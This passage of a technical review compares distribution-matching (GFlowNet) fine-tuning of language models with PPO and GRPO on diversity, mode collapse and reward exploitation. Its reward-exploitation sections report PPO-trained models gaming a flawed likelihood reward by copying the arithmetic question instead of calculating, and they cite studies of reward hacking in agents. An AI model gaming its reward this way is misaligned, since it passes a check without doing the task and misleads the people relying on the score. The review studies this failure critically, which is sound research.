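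Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its choices at each position, and structural diversity measures how different the molecules are from each other. With the ranked queue, RapTB mainly corrected the length bias. Submodular replay raised both the score and the diversity for trajectory balance and for RapTB, and with it RapTB added very little apart from longer molecules. It lowered the average score of subtrajectory balance from 0.755 to 0.736. On the expression task, it still doubled the number of different solutions.

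The ablations, which removed one part at a time, link individual parts to specific improvements. Without credit for later success, RapTB's structural diversity fell from 0.860 to 0.805. When its additional loss could change the stopping probabilities, the average length fell from 6.1 to 3.4 tokens, almost back to the level of ordinary trajectory balance. The full rule for selecting stored answers is a compromise between reward and diversity. Selecting by reward alone gave the highest score, 0.878, while selecting by diversity alone gave the highest structural diversity, 0.942, but a score of only 0.741.

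Feedback on the beginnings of answers doesn't always help. The researchers also tried averaging the ordinary residual over every beginning of an answer. This raised the number of different solutions on the expression task from 5 to 142, but on molecules it shortened the average length to 2.9 tokens and reduced token entropy to 0.67. They explain that early residuals are already small, so a model can easily lower the average by writing short answers.

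### Failure to learn and collapse after success

Wang and colleagues also trained the same model with PPO and GRPO. The expression task doesn't support their interpretation that reward maximization concentrates on the single best answer. Only 0.3% of the draws after PPO and 0.2% after GRPO were correct, or about 19 and 13 out of 6,400, and in each case all the correct draws were the same expression. These models may have lost variety, but they hadn't learned to earn the reward reliably, so the runs can't show how success leads to collapse.

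Rare rewards are a likely explanation. When every expression in a GRPO group fails, the model gets no signal about how to improve, and the PPO and GRPO runs had no replay buffer to preserve a rare success.

Collapse did occur on the molecule task, which is a better test because both methods learned to write valid molecules. PPO produced practically the same molecule over and over. GRPO's token entropy was at most 0.98, equivalent to an even choice among two or three tokens at each position, compared with about twelve for trajectory balance.

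But neither PPO nor GRPO converged on the best molecule. A model that always wrote the highest-scoring molecule would average at least as high a score as any sampler, yet PPO averaged 0.604 and GRPO 0.661, both below trajectory balance's 0.717. Both seem to have stopped exploring early and converged on mediocre molecules. The difference in objectives can't fully explain this, because trajectory balance and reinforcement learning with a matching KL penalty take the same average step on fresh samples. The replay buffer, the sampling temperatures and the strength of the penalty may account for much of the gap.

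### FlowRL on mathematics and code

Wang's tasks have answers of at most a few dozen tokens. Zhu and colleagues tested distribution matching on solutions to math and programming problems of up to 8,192 tokens. Their method, FlowRL, uses the trajectory balance residual with β = 15 and a learned log Z. Like GFlowRL, it divides log-probabilities by answer length and reweights answers sampled from a slightly older version of the model.

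FlowRL rescales the outside scores within each group of eight answers by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, so the target depends on the group. The gap between correct and incorrect answers is about 3.0 if one answer in eight is correct and 2.0 if four are. The target therefore favors a correct answer more strongly on a problem the model rarely solves than on one it solves half the time.

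The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. The mathematics columns show averages over six benchmarks, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Method | Mathematics, 32 billion parameters | Mathematics, 7 billion | LiveCodeBench, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.68 | 23.02 | 30.68 |
| GRPO | 38.34 | 32.48 | 32.75 |
| PPO | 43.25 | 31.98 | 35.10 |
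| FlowRL | 48.39 | 35.63 | 37.43 |

FlowRL's headline gain of ten points over GRPO is for the 32-billion-parameter model. With 7 billion parameters, the gain was about three points. On one set of competition problems, the smaller model did worse with FlowRL, solving 54.5% compared with 64.5% after GRPO. The larger model did worse on one benchmark after GRPO than before training, so part of FlowRL's lead may come from a weak GRPO run.

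Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains to more varied exploration, but their ablation shows that the gains also depended on correcting for older samples, which came from a slightly different model. Without this correction, the smaller model's average fell from 35.63% to 26.71%, below both GRPO and PPO, so matching a distribution was not enough by itself to beat the baselines.

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the diversity of each method's answers to problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, the most diverse of the baselines. In one example, the task was to find the smallest sphere that can hold every box with a surface area of 54 and a volume of 23. GRPO's solution applied the same inequality three times without making progress. FlowRL's solution set two of the box's side lengths equal, which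 led to a cubic equation with the root 2, and reached the correct answer.

This is weaker evidence than counting different correct expressions. The judge saw all the answers, and even the larger FlowRL model solved only about 23% of these problems, so most of the answers judged were wrong. A model can also make many different mistakes while using the same approach in all its correct solutions. The programming results are a more useful check. FlowRL solved 56.3% of the LiveCodeBench problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 52.3% for GRPO and 49.5% before training. This suggests that FlowRL's extra variety, or its higher accuracy, helped it solve problems that the other models did not solve at all.

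### Precision and coverage in formal proofs

Repeated attempts can also be used to measure the harm from collapse. *Precision* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and *coverage* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts. A collapsed model can gain precision but lose coverage, because it no longer samples the unusual approaches that some problems need.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* tests this trade-off with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 theorems, then had it write 256 proofs for each of 200 other theorems. They trained the model to match the filtered model, using a parameter α to move the divergence from the forward KL at α = 0 toward the usual KL divergence as α approaches 1.

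For a correct proof, the training signal is (target probability / current probability)^(1 − α) − 1, up to a fixed limit. For an incorrect proof, it is −1. Suppose the model writes one correct proof a thousand times as often as the target requires. At α = 0.25, that proof gets a signal of −0.99, almost as low as the signal for an incorrect proof, so its probability falls and leaves more probability for other proofs. At α = 0.999, the signal is −0.007, close to the zero that a correct proof gets when its probability matches the target. Training then separates correct from incorrect proofs but does little to restore the balance among the correct ones.

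The results follow this pattern. Lemma entropy in the table measures the variety of previously proved results that the proofs use.

| Training | Precision, one attempt | Coverage, 256 attempts | Lemma entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
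| GRPO, strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |

GRPO without a penalty raised precision by almost 15 points, but the original model overtook it at about 16 attempts per theorem and solved 11 more of the 200 theorems with 256 attempts each. On one theorem that the researchers examined, GRPO wrote 16 identical proofs. With α = 0.25, training improved both precision and coverage, though coverage rose by only four theorems. A difference of this size may be noise, since α values of 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97 solved 169, 172 and 163 theorems, with no steady trend.

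The researchers conclude that the divergence, not the target, causes the loss of diversity. Their comparison across values of α supports this for pass-or-fail grading, because diversity fell as α rose while the target stayed the same. GX-Chen's objection still applies to other cases, such as graded scores with a large β, where the target itself can have a single peak.

The comparison with GRPO is less clear because the main GRPO run had no KL penalty, so its objective gave no incentive to keep the reference model's mixture of correct proofs. A penalty of 0.1, which corresponds to β = 10, brought coverage back to 87.0%, within three theorems of the best result. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore preserve most of the coverage in this task if the penalty is strong enough, but it loses much of the gain in precision.

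It is also unclear how the divergence has its effect. It may change the path training takes, or it may change where training ends when the model can't represent the target exactly. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* proposes starting with a low α and raising it gradually. If a model trained this way kept more variety than one trained at a high α throughout, the path would matter. If both ended with the same coverage, the model's limited capacity would be the more likely cause.

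## Reward exploitation: what the arithmetic experiment shows

Hu and colleagues hope that sampling in proportion to reward guards against reward exploitation as well as mode collapse. Their main evidence is an experiment with simple arithmetic.

### Sums with a limited calculator

The researchers gave questions such as 6 − 0 − 4 − 8 to the same GPT-J model they used for the random-number task. The model had to write a chain of thought with the help of a calculator. Whenever it wrote an equals sign, the calculator combined the two terms before it and inserted the result. Because the calculator handled only two terms at a time, the model had to plan the steps: 6 − 0 = 6, then 6 − 4 = 2, then 2 − 8 = −6.

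Training used 1,000 questions with answers, and each question had three or four numbers. Another 50 examples, each with a correct chain, seeded the replay buffer. Questions with five numbers appeared only in the test.

The reward was the probability that the frozen model assigned to the chain followed by the right answer, and no program checked the chains. This reward was unreliable because the frozen model sometimes assigned a very high probability to wrong chains. Hu and colleagues therefore put three worked examples before the question when computing the reward, which helped somewhat. The model being trained received only the question.

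The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 10.2 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Prompt with 20 examples | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

PPO did worse than a prompt with 20 worked examples because it learned to exploit the reward. For 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, the PPO-trained model repeated the sum and stopped. The text had no equals sign, so the calculator never ran, but the frozen model still gave the text a high reward because language models tend to give repetition a high probability. The GFlowNet-trained model wrote 8 + 7 = 15, 15 + 2 = 17, 17 + 7 = 24.

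Hu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in objectives. They argue that PPO settled on a single peak of a flawed reward, while matching the whole distribution avoided this collapse and so was robust to the flaw. They cite a theorem about maximum-entropy reinforcement learning in support.

### What the reward preferred

Their appendix prints the logarithm of the reward for three pairs of chains, which makes it possible to check the explanation. Each pair consists of PPO's chain and a correct one that works through the sum step by step:

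| Question | PPO's chain | Log reward of PPO's chain | Log reward of the correct chain | Ratio of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 9 + 8 | 1 − 9 − 8 | −13.17 | −27.75 | 2.1 million |
| 8 + 7 + 2 + 7 | 8 + 7 + 2 + 7 | −2.39 | −11.72 | 11,000 |
| 7 − 5 + 8 − 0 − 6 | 7 − 5 + | −1.22 | −7.99 | 870 |

At a reward temperature of 1, the last column also shows how many times more probable PPO's chain is than the correct one under the target. For the second question, that ratio is exp(−2.39 + 11.72), or about 11,000. A model that matched this target exactly would write the correct chain less than once in 11,000 answers, and would copy the question far more often. It would exploit the reward too, because the reward's flaw is part of the distribution it matches. This inference rests on three printed examples, which may not be typical, and Hu and colleagues do not draw it.

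The explanation still fails when the reward temperature is taken into account, because no temperature changes the order of the rewards, so none can make the correct chain the more probable one. The training program raised the reward to the power 1/T, and T fell from 1.1 to 0.5 over the first 150 of 1,000 steps. The paper doesn't specify whether the printed values include this power. If they don't, the final target squares the ratios in the table, to about 4.6 trillion, 127 million and 760,000. If they already include the final power, the ratios in the table are those of the final target.

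The length limits of 5 to 20 tokens per chain don't rule out the exploit either. If each number, sign and comma counts as one token, PPO's first two chains have five and seven tokens. The third has four, so the limit may have excluded it, but a fuller copy of the same question would have been long enough.

Two of the rows have oddities. In a conference talk, Hu and colleagues print the first pair of rewards for the question 1 − 9 − 8, which would make PPO's chain an exact copy. In the third row, a log reward of −1.22 corresponds to a 30% probability for the chain and the right answer together, even though PPO solved only 5.6% of the five-number questions. This question may have been easy for the model, or the printed values may leave out the answer. If the answer is left out, the correct chains should have higher rewards than the table shows, because they make the right answer more likely.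 But even if a correct chain made it 20 times as likely, PPO's chains would still be about 107,000, 560 and 44 times as probable under the target.

The number of correct chains can't make up the difference either. The sound strategy would need thousands of equally probable chains to match the probability of the single copied question, but four numbers can be added in only a few dozen orders.

Much of the copy's advantage probably comes from being short. For the second question, the copy has seven tokens and the correct chain has 17. At T = 1, this kind of reward amplifies a chain only to the extent that it makes the right answer more likely, and copying the question probably doesn't make it much more likely. So the copy would dominate the target mainly because the frozen model already gives it a high probability. Lowering T to 0.5 squares that advantage.

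PPO and GFlowNet fine-tuning also had similar ideal solutions. PPO's KL penalty had an initial weight of 0.2. If its score was the log reward, its ideal solution at that weight was proportional to the starting model's probability times the fifth power of the reward. The GFlowNet's final target had the same form, but with the reward squared. The fifth power favors the copied question more strongly, but both favor it, so the ideal solutions can't explain why only PPO ended up copying.

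The GFlowNet-trained model's remaining errors are also evidence against robustness. It sometimes dropped a number or copied the wrong number or operator. For 8 + 5 − 1 − 4 + 5, it added 4, then subtracted it, and never added the final 5. Hu and colleagues suspect that the trained model often produced such chains because the frozen model rewarded them as highly as correct ones.

### What the fifty demonstrations did

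In an ablation, the researchers varied the number of correct chains that seeded the buffer. The table again gives accuracy in percent:

| Question length | No demonstrations | 10 demonstrations | 25 demonstrations | 50 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 numbers | 22.6 | 58.6 | 48.8 | 95.2 |
| 4 numbers | 5.8 | 52.3 | 56.8 | 75.4 |
| 5 numbers | 3.4 | 20.2 | 24.6 | 40.7 |

Without demonstrations, GFlowNet fine-tuning scored below PPO at all three question lengths. On the longer questions, it was about as accurate as the untrained model. The table has no error bars, and the dip from 58.6% to 48.8% suggests considerable noise, so the small gaps to PPO may be chance. The loss of about 70 points on three- and four-number questions is far too large to be chance.

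The main comparison with PPO therefore changed both the training method and whether the demonstrations were available during training. PPO trains on fresh samples from the current model, so its updates never used the demonstrations, while the GFlowNet-trained model could replay them throughout training.

Hu and colleagues suggest that good chains are very hard to find without seeds. They don't report what the unseeded model wrote. If it copied the question as PPO did, that would be direct evidence that distribution matching can exploit a flawed reward. But it may have failed in some other way, and we can't tell which happened from accuracy alone.

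GFlowNet fine-tuning with only ten demonstrations reached 52.3% accuracy on four-number questions, while supervised fine-tuning on written-out chains reached 19.6%. The demonstrations therefore don't fully explain the result. Training on the other 1,000 questions evidently helped the model extend the demonstrated method, even though the reward was unreliable.

Incomplete convergence probably also contributed. If the second question is typical, a model that solves 75.4% of four-number questions must be very far from its target. The test results also missed some of the variety in the model's outputs, because the researchers sampled chains at temperature 0.1 and combined the answers from ten of them. At that temperature, a token with a 60% probability is chosen over a 40% alternative about 98% of the time. We can therefore learn little from the accuracy figures about how often the model would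 copy the question in ordinary sampling.

Training can settle far from the target because of the samples it uses. The subtrajectory loss compares stopping points within one text, so it connects a correct chain to a copied question only through any opening they share. If the batches contain mostly demonstrations and similar chains, the loss can be low even though the model gives the copied question much too little probability.

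This could change quickly if the model sampled the copy. Suppose the model answers 8 + 7 + 2 + 7 with the correct chain three times out of four and with the copy once in 10,000. Under trajectory balance, the two residuals would differ by about 18, which is 11 times the mouse's residual in the cat story. Longer training with more fresh samples might therefore have made the model worse at arithmetic. Nobody appears to have tested this.

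Seeding has the most direct support of the three explanations, because removing the demonstrations also removed the advantage over PPO. The reward table implies incomplete convergence if its rows are typical. The experiment does not isolate a benefit of matching the distribution, although the loss helped indirectly by letting the model learn from stored demonstrations. A fairer test would first fine-tune the model on the 50 chains, start both methods from that fine-tuned model, and count copied questions in ordinary samples from each.

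### What the robustness theorem covers

The theorem behind the robustness claim comes from *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021). *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) contains an earlier version. If the reward in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is the logarithm of the GFlowNet reward and the randomness bonus has a weight of 1, the ideal solution is exactly the GFlowNet's target distribution.

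Eysenbach and Levine prove that this objective is equivalent to a game against an opponent. The opponent sees how the model behaves and replaces the reward r with the reward r′ that hurts it most. For a single prompt, the opponent can choose any r′ that satisfies

log Σ exp(r(y) − r′(y)) ≤ ε

where the sum runs over all answers and ε is the opponent's budget. Apart from a constant, the worst choice is r′(y) = r(y) − log π(y). Under this reward, an answer that the model gives half the time loses 13 points relative to one that it gives once in a million times. A model that always gives the same answer is thus an easy target, while a varied model has other answers to fall back on.

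Ordinary reinforcement learning taught a simulated robot to push a puck along one path. When researchers added an obstacle to that path after training, the robot almost always hit it. With maximum-entropy training, the robot used many paths, and some went around the obstacle. In another task, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole. Only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded when the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 centimeters, and both policies failed when it moved farther.

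The theorem covers only limited overestimates of the reward, so its guarantee excludes exploits with hugely inflated scores. An answer scored more than ε above its true reward would push the sum over the limit by itself. Eysenbach and Levine also find that robustness requires a relatively large weight on entropy. In the arithmetic experiment, lowering T from 1.1 to 0.5 cut that weight by more than half.

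Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only a minimum reward, which may be far below what a better model could earn. Suppose the copied question and the correct chain were the only two possible answers to 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, and the score were accurate except for being 20 points too low for the correct chain. The theorem covers this error, but a sampler that matched the target at T = 1 would copy the question more than 9,999 times in 10,000. Its average true reward would be about −2.39, which meets the guarantee, while a model that always wrote the correct chain would earn 8.28.

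### When a few answers have enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the KL penalty that developers add to stop a model from exploiting its reward. It treats the reward as an answer's true usefulness plus an error. The penalty's success depends on whether the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

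For example, suppose that the reference model's answers have an error above t with probability 1/t². An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a million answers. If training raises that rate to 1%, the average reward increases by at least about 10, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. If training instead raises the rate of errors above a million to one in 100,000, the average reward again increases by at least about 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.00015. If the probability of an error above t were exp(−t), each of these gains would require a KL divergence of about 10.

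Kwa and colleagues prove the general result that, with a heavy-tailed reward, some models have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. If true usefulness has a light tail, these models are no more useful than the reference model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

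Heavy-tailed rewards cause a related problem for a sampler that matches a distribution. The average of exp(β r) that defines Z is infinite for every positive β, so the target distribution doesn't exist. Real models write texts of limited length, which keeps Z finite, but a few extreme answers could still contribute nearly all of Z.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty can make the ideal solution as useful as one likes, provided that the error and the true usefulness are independent and both have light tails, and that usefulness has no upper limit. They add that real rewards seem to violate the independence assumption.

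They tested two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts from a chat model. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs that got unusually high rewards from the larger model. Using the best of these in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

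The arithmetic exploit doesn't come from a heavy tail of high rewards, because the reward is a log-probability and can't exceed zero. But the encouraging result still doesn't apply, because the reward's errors depend on how useful the text is. Copied questions get inflated rewards because they are short and repetitive, and for the same reasons they contain none of the calculation.

### Later evidence on language models

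Some researchers have since replaced likelihood rewards with more reliable ones. Cho and colleagues trained a GFlowNet to write prompts and at first rewarded each prompt by how likely it made the correct training answers. On most tasks, this likelihood correlated only weakly with test accuracy. They switched to a reward equal to the number of correct answers plus a small constant. If two prompts have equal reference probabilities, one that gets 60 examples right now has about twice the weight of one that gets 30.

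Hu and colleagues had already fixed a reward in their story task. None of the pretrained models gave plausible stories a high probability, so they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on the story dataset and used it as the scorer. In their talk, they list a good base model as an assumption of the method.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) casts doubt on entropy as a general remedy for reward hacking. It studies agents in simple grid worlds designed for safety research. Reward hacking persisted in models of up to 14 billion parameters, and changing the prompts, the credit assignment or the strength of entropy regularization did not remove it. These experiments test GFlowNet fine-tuning only indirectly, because adding an entropy bonus differs from matching a target that includes a reference model.

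Sampling from a reward-based target can also lead to reward hacking without any fine-tuning. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) study methods that approximate such a target at inference time. To reduce reward hacking, they adjust the reference model's temperature and combine several generative and reward models.

*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for image generators, a GFlowNet-based method and several KL-regularized methods minimize the same general loss. They differ mainly in how they estimate the direction of higher reward and how strongly they push toward it. This gives little reason to expect the GFlowNet-based method to be inherently safer with a flawed reward.

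Liu and colleagues report that GFlowRL had the highest average success rate on two red-teaming benchmarks, counting only the first attempt at each attack. Its ability to find successful attacks could also help it find flaws in a grader, as TBA's larger searches could.

None of these results measures how often a GFlowNet-trained language model exploits its reward compared with a reward-maximizing model trained on the same data. Such measurements appear to be rare, and there is still little direct evidence that distribution matching prevents reward exploitation in language models.

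## Strategies inherited from pretraining

Pretraining can leave a model with general strategies, such as writing a program to solve a word problem or recalling an answer it has seen before. Most evidence on how fine-tuning changes the frequency of these strategies comes from reward-maximizing reinforcement learning. These results are relevant here because, with fresh samples and a matching KL penalty, that method makes the same average update as on-policy GFlowNet fine-tuning. But some of the experiments used a weak KL penalty or none, and one result may depend on a detail of GRPO that trajectory balance lacks.

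### Selection, popularity and spread

A strategy can grow because it scores better than the alternatives. With a pass-or-fail grader and a large β, the target multiplies a strategy's share by

the strategy's pass rate / the model's overall pass rate

If a strategy passes 60% of the time and the model passes 40% of the time overall, the strategy's share is 1.5 times as large in the target as in the original model. Matching the target therefore increases the strategy's share, but only by that factor.

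A strategy's share can also grow just because it is common. Suppose a model uses method A for 60% of its answers, B for 30% and C for 10%, where A and B always pass and C always fails. Reward maximization with no KL penalty changes each method's logit by its probability times the gap between its reward and the average. A's logit rises by 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and B's by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so A's lead widens even though B is just as good. By the time C has fallen to 1%, A has about 79% and B about 20%. A matched target would prevent this by keeping the ratio of A to B at two to one.

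Finally, a strategy can spread to prompts where it doesn't increase reward, because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. A target limits this spread only on training prompts, because the program computes residuals only on those. A model could therefore match its target on every training prompt and still use the strategy far too often on other prompts.

### Training on a known mixture

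Developers rarely publish their pretraining data, which makes it hard to trace a strategy to its origin. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) therefore pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on mathematical text. The text included different amounts of three collections of solved problems, each with a recognizable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written as code in two different styles, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language. They then trained the models on grade-school math problems, mostly with PPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

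After pretraining on all three collections, the smaller model switched to writing only TinyGSM-style code within one pass over the problems. Its accuracy rose most during the same period. The share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell slightly toward the end of training.

The smaller models' shift toward TinyGSM looks like selection, since TinyGSM was usually their most accurate format at the start, but the shift seems larger than the target would produce. In one run, the model began with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, then switched mainly to TinyGSM. Under the filtered model, TinyGSM would reach 90% of the solutions in these two formats only if its pass rate were about 20 times that of OpenMathInstruct1.

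Selection can't explain another run, in which Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data. The model began with shares of the two formats similar to those in the first run, and TinyGSM was again more accurate, but the model converged almost entirely on OpenMathInstruct1 and ended up less accurate than the model from the first run. If the pass rates were similar from problem to problem, a matched target would have kept TinyGSM above 31% of the solutions in the two formats. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure mode of reinforcement learning. The popularity of OpenMathInstruct1 may have contributed, but it can't fully explain the result, because the format was about as popular in the first run, where TinyGSM became dominant.

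The 1-billion-parameter model converged on ordinary language, which was its least common format at the start and less accurate than TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better at reaching correct answers in ordinary language. A format may therefore become dominant because training can improve it the most. The target doesn't account for how much a format can improve, because it depends only on the reference model's probabilities and the scores of finished answers.

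The KL penalty also had an effect that the target doesn't predict. The smaller model kept only one format with a penalty weight of 0.001, but kept some ordinary-language solutions with a weight of 0.01, at about the same accuracy. These weights correspond to β = 1,000 and β = 100, and with pass-or-fail scores both targets are practically the filtered model. The difference must come from the training path or from what the network can represent.

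Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration, which is closer to matching the filtered model. It samples 64 solutions per problem from the original model, keeps the correct ones, removes duplicates and trains the original model to imitate those that remain. The outputs shifted only mildly toward one format, but accuracy was consistently lower than with PPO. The researchers attribute the mild shift to restarting from the original model in each round.

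In posterior sampling, whole formats can also rise and fall together within a few hundred or thousand updates. The target doesn't imply that the model will converge on a single format, but a GFlowNet-trained model can still collapse because of its samples, as happened in the experiment with expressions equal to 24.

Phrasing changed along with strategy. A model pretrained on TinyGSM alone at first used both single and double quotation marks around its notes in the code, but PPO made it converge on one type. The choice of quotation marks doesn't affect whether a solution is correct, so that type became more common without directly increasing the reward.

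### A coding habit that grew under random rewards

A cleaner test of popularity is to remove the useful information from the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO and five different rewards. They measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, where it started at 49.4%:

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
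|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers and then made up the program's output, since it had no way to run the code. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. With every reward except the coin toss, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps. With the coin toss, it rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%.

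To test whether code itself raised accuracy, the researchers made the untrained model begin each answer with a sentence saying it would use Python, and its accuracy rose to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of every model tested outside the Qwen2.5-Math family except Qwen2.5-1.5B. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 36.8% to 8.2%, while Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had never written code before, rose from 3.0% to 13.0%. Random and other uninformative rewards mostly failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

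The increased use of code explains only part of the gain. If the share of answers using code had risen to 95.6%, and answers with and without code had kept their original accuracy, overall accuracy would have risen by about 10 points, less than half of the 21.4 points gained with the coin toss. Shao and colleagues present code as a case study and mention less repetition as another behavior that training can bring out.

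Their figures also make it possible to compare reward maximization with the filtered model. The table treats every problem as average, so the middle column is only a rough estimate:

| Model and strategy | Share before training | Share in the filtered model | Share after informative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, code | 65% | 80% | about 90% at first |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary language | 8% | 12% | at least 29% |

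Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model, used code in 92% of its answers, even though it was right 61.5% of the time without code and 39.9% with it. Training switched many of its answers from code to ordinary language. This accounted for 94% of its 30.6-point gain, so at least 29% of the test answers must have switched. Filtering for correct answers would change the mix of strategies much less, because it keeps every correct answer, including those from a strategy that usually fails. Posterior sampling would amplify the better strategy in both models, but less strongly than reward maximization did.

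With coin-toss scores, a matched target would leave the share of code at 65%. Every answer has the same average score, so the average update is zero when the model equals the reference model. Limiting extreme residuals, as GFlowRL does, wouldn't change this, because the random scores give every answer the same distribution of residuals when the two models are equal. Any average effect on the update is then the same for all answers and cancels.

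However, the pull back to 65% could be weak. If code had drifted to 90%, trajectory balance would add about 0.33 to the residual of a typical answer with code and subtract 1.25 from that of an answer without it. At β = 10, a random score of 0 or 1 shifts each residual up or down by 5. The program would need many samples before the pull stood out from this noise.

### The dispute over clipping and memory

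The first version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism to future work. In the revised version of February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the growth of the habit to clipping in GRPO.

GRPO may take several updates on the same batch of answers, and it uses a rule called clipping to limit them. Once a token's probability is more than 20% above its value when the batch was generated, answers with above-average rewards no longer raise it, but answers with below-average rewards can still lower it. If the probability is more than 20% below the original value, the reverse is true. A token that starts at 1% can cross either limit, but one that starts at 85% can't cross the upper limit because that would require a probability above 102%. Clipping can therefore lower the probability of rare tokens that have risen, but not of very common ones. When Shao's team disabled clipping, random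 rewards no longer reliably increased code use or accuracy, although single runs varied widely.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the same settings and reached a different conclusion. In their runs, accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary learning signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

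The calculation compares average sizes and ignores direction, which weakens it as evidence. With random rewards, the ordinary signal points up as often as down and mostly cancels over time. A correction one seventeenth as large that always pointed the same way would match the accumulated noise after about 300 steps, about the length of Shao's main runs. The comparison of runs with and without clipping is stronger evidence against Shao's explanation of the accuracy gain.

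Chen and colleagues find that clipping makes the model's output less varied. With random rewards, entropy fell when clipping was on and rose when it was off. Clipping may therefore make common strategies more common without causing the higher accuracy. Their KL weight was zero, so no term in the objective pulled the model back toward its starting mixture of strategies. The clipping result doesn't apply to plain trajectory balance, which doesn't limit token probabilities in this way.

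Stronger models may benefit more from training with random rewards because more of their sampled answers are correct. A distilled Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of unclipped training with random rewards, but its gradients exploded around step 150. Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed little improvement on harder problems.

The latent strategy may also have been recalling memorized solutions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when shown only the first 60% of each problem's text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to a circuit that retrieves stored solutions. During training with uninformative rewards, the model became more confident in its answers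 but got worse at predicting the question text, which fits recall better than reasoning.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results, and argue that some were measured incorrectly. A starting score that is too low makes any later gain look larger. Shao's team also found that the starting score depended heavily on the prompt, and that even meaningless filler text could raise it. Both points weaken the claim about accuracy more than the claim about the habit of writing code, because the share of answers with code is a simple count.

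*Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Every explanation involving a latent strategy, whether code or recall, still depends on what the model learned before fine-tuning.

### Re-weighting or new behavior

Shao and colleagues think their results support the hypothesis that reinforcement learning, at the scale used in open research, brings out existing abilities rather than teaching new ones. They cite several papers in support of it, including *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). If the hypothesis were true, amplification would account for nearly all of the effect of reinforcement learning at that scale.

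The hypothesis is hard to state precisely because a language model gives some probability to every possible text, so in a strict sense, all fine-tuning re-weights texts that the model could already write. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the solution about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 90%, it succeeds in 35% of attempts. One could describe this as amplifying a latent strategy by a factor of 357 or as learning to do the steps properly.

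Some results are hard to explain as a simple change in the mixture of strategies. When Shao's team rewarded correct answers, the share of answers with code first rose, then fell as the model's answers in ordinary language became more accurate. They take this as a sign of real learning. When answers with code earned no reward, rewarding correct answers still improved accuracy, but rewarding the model for putting its answer in a box no longer helped.

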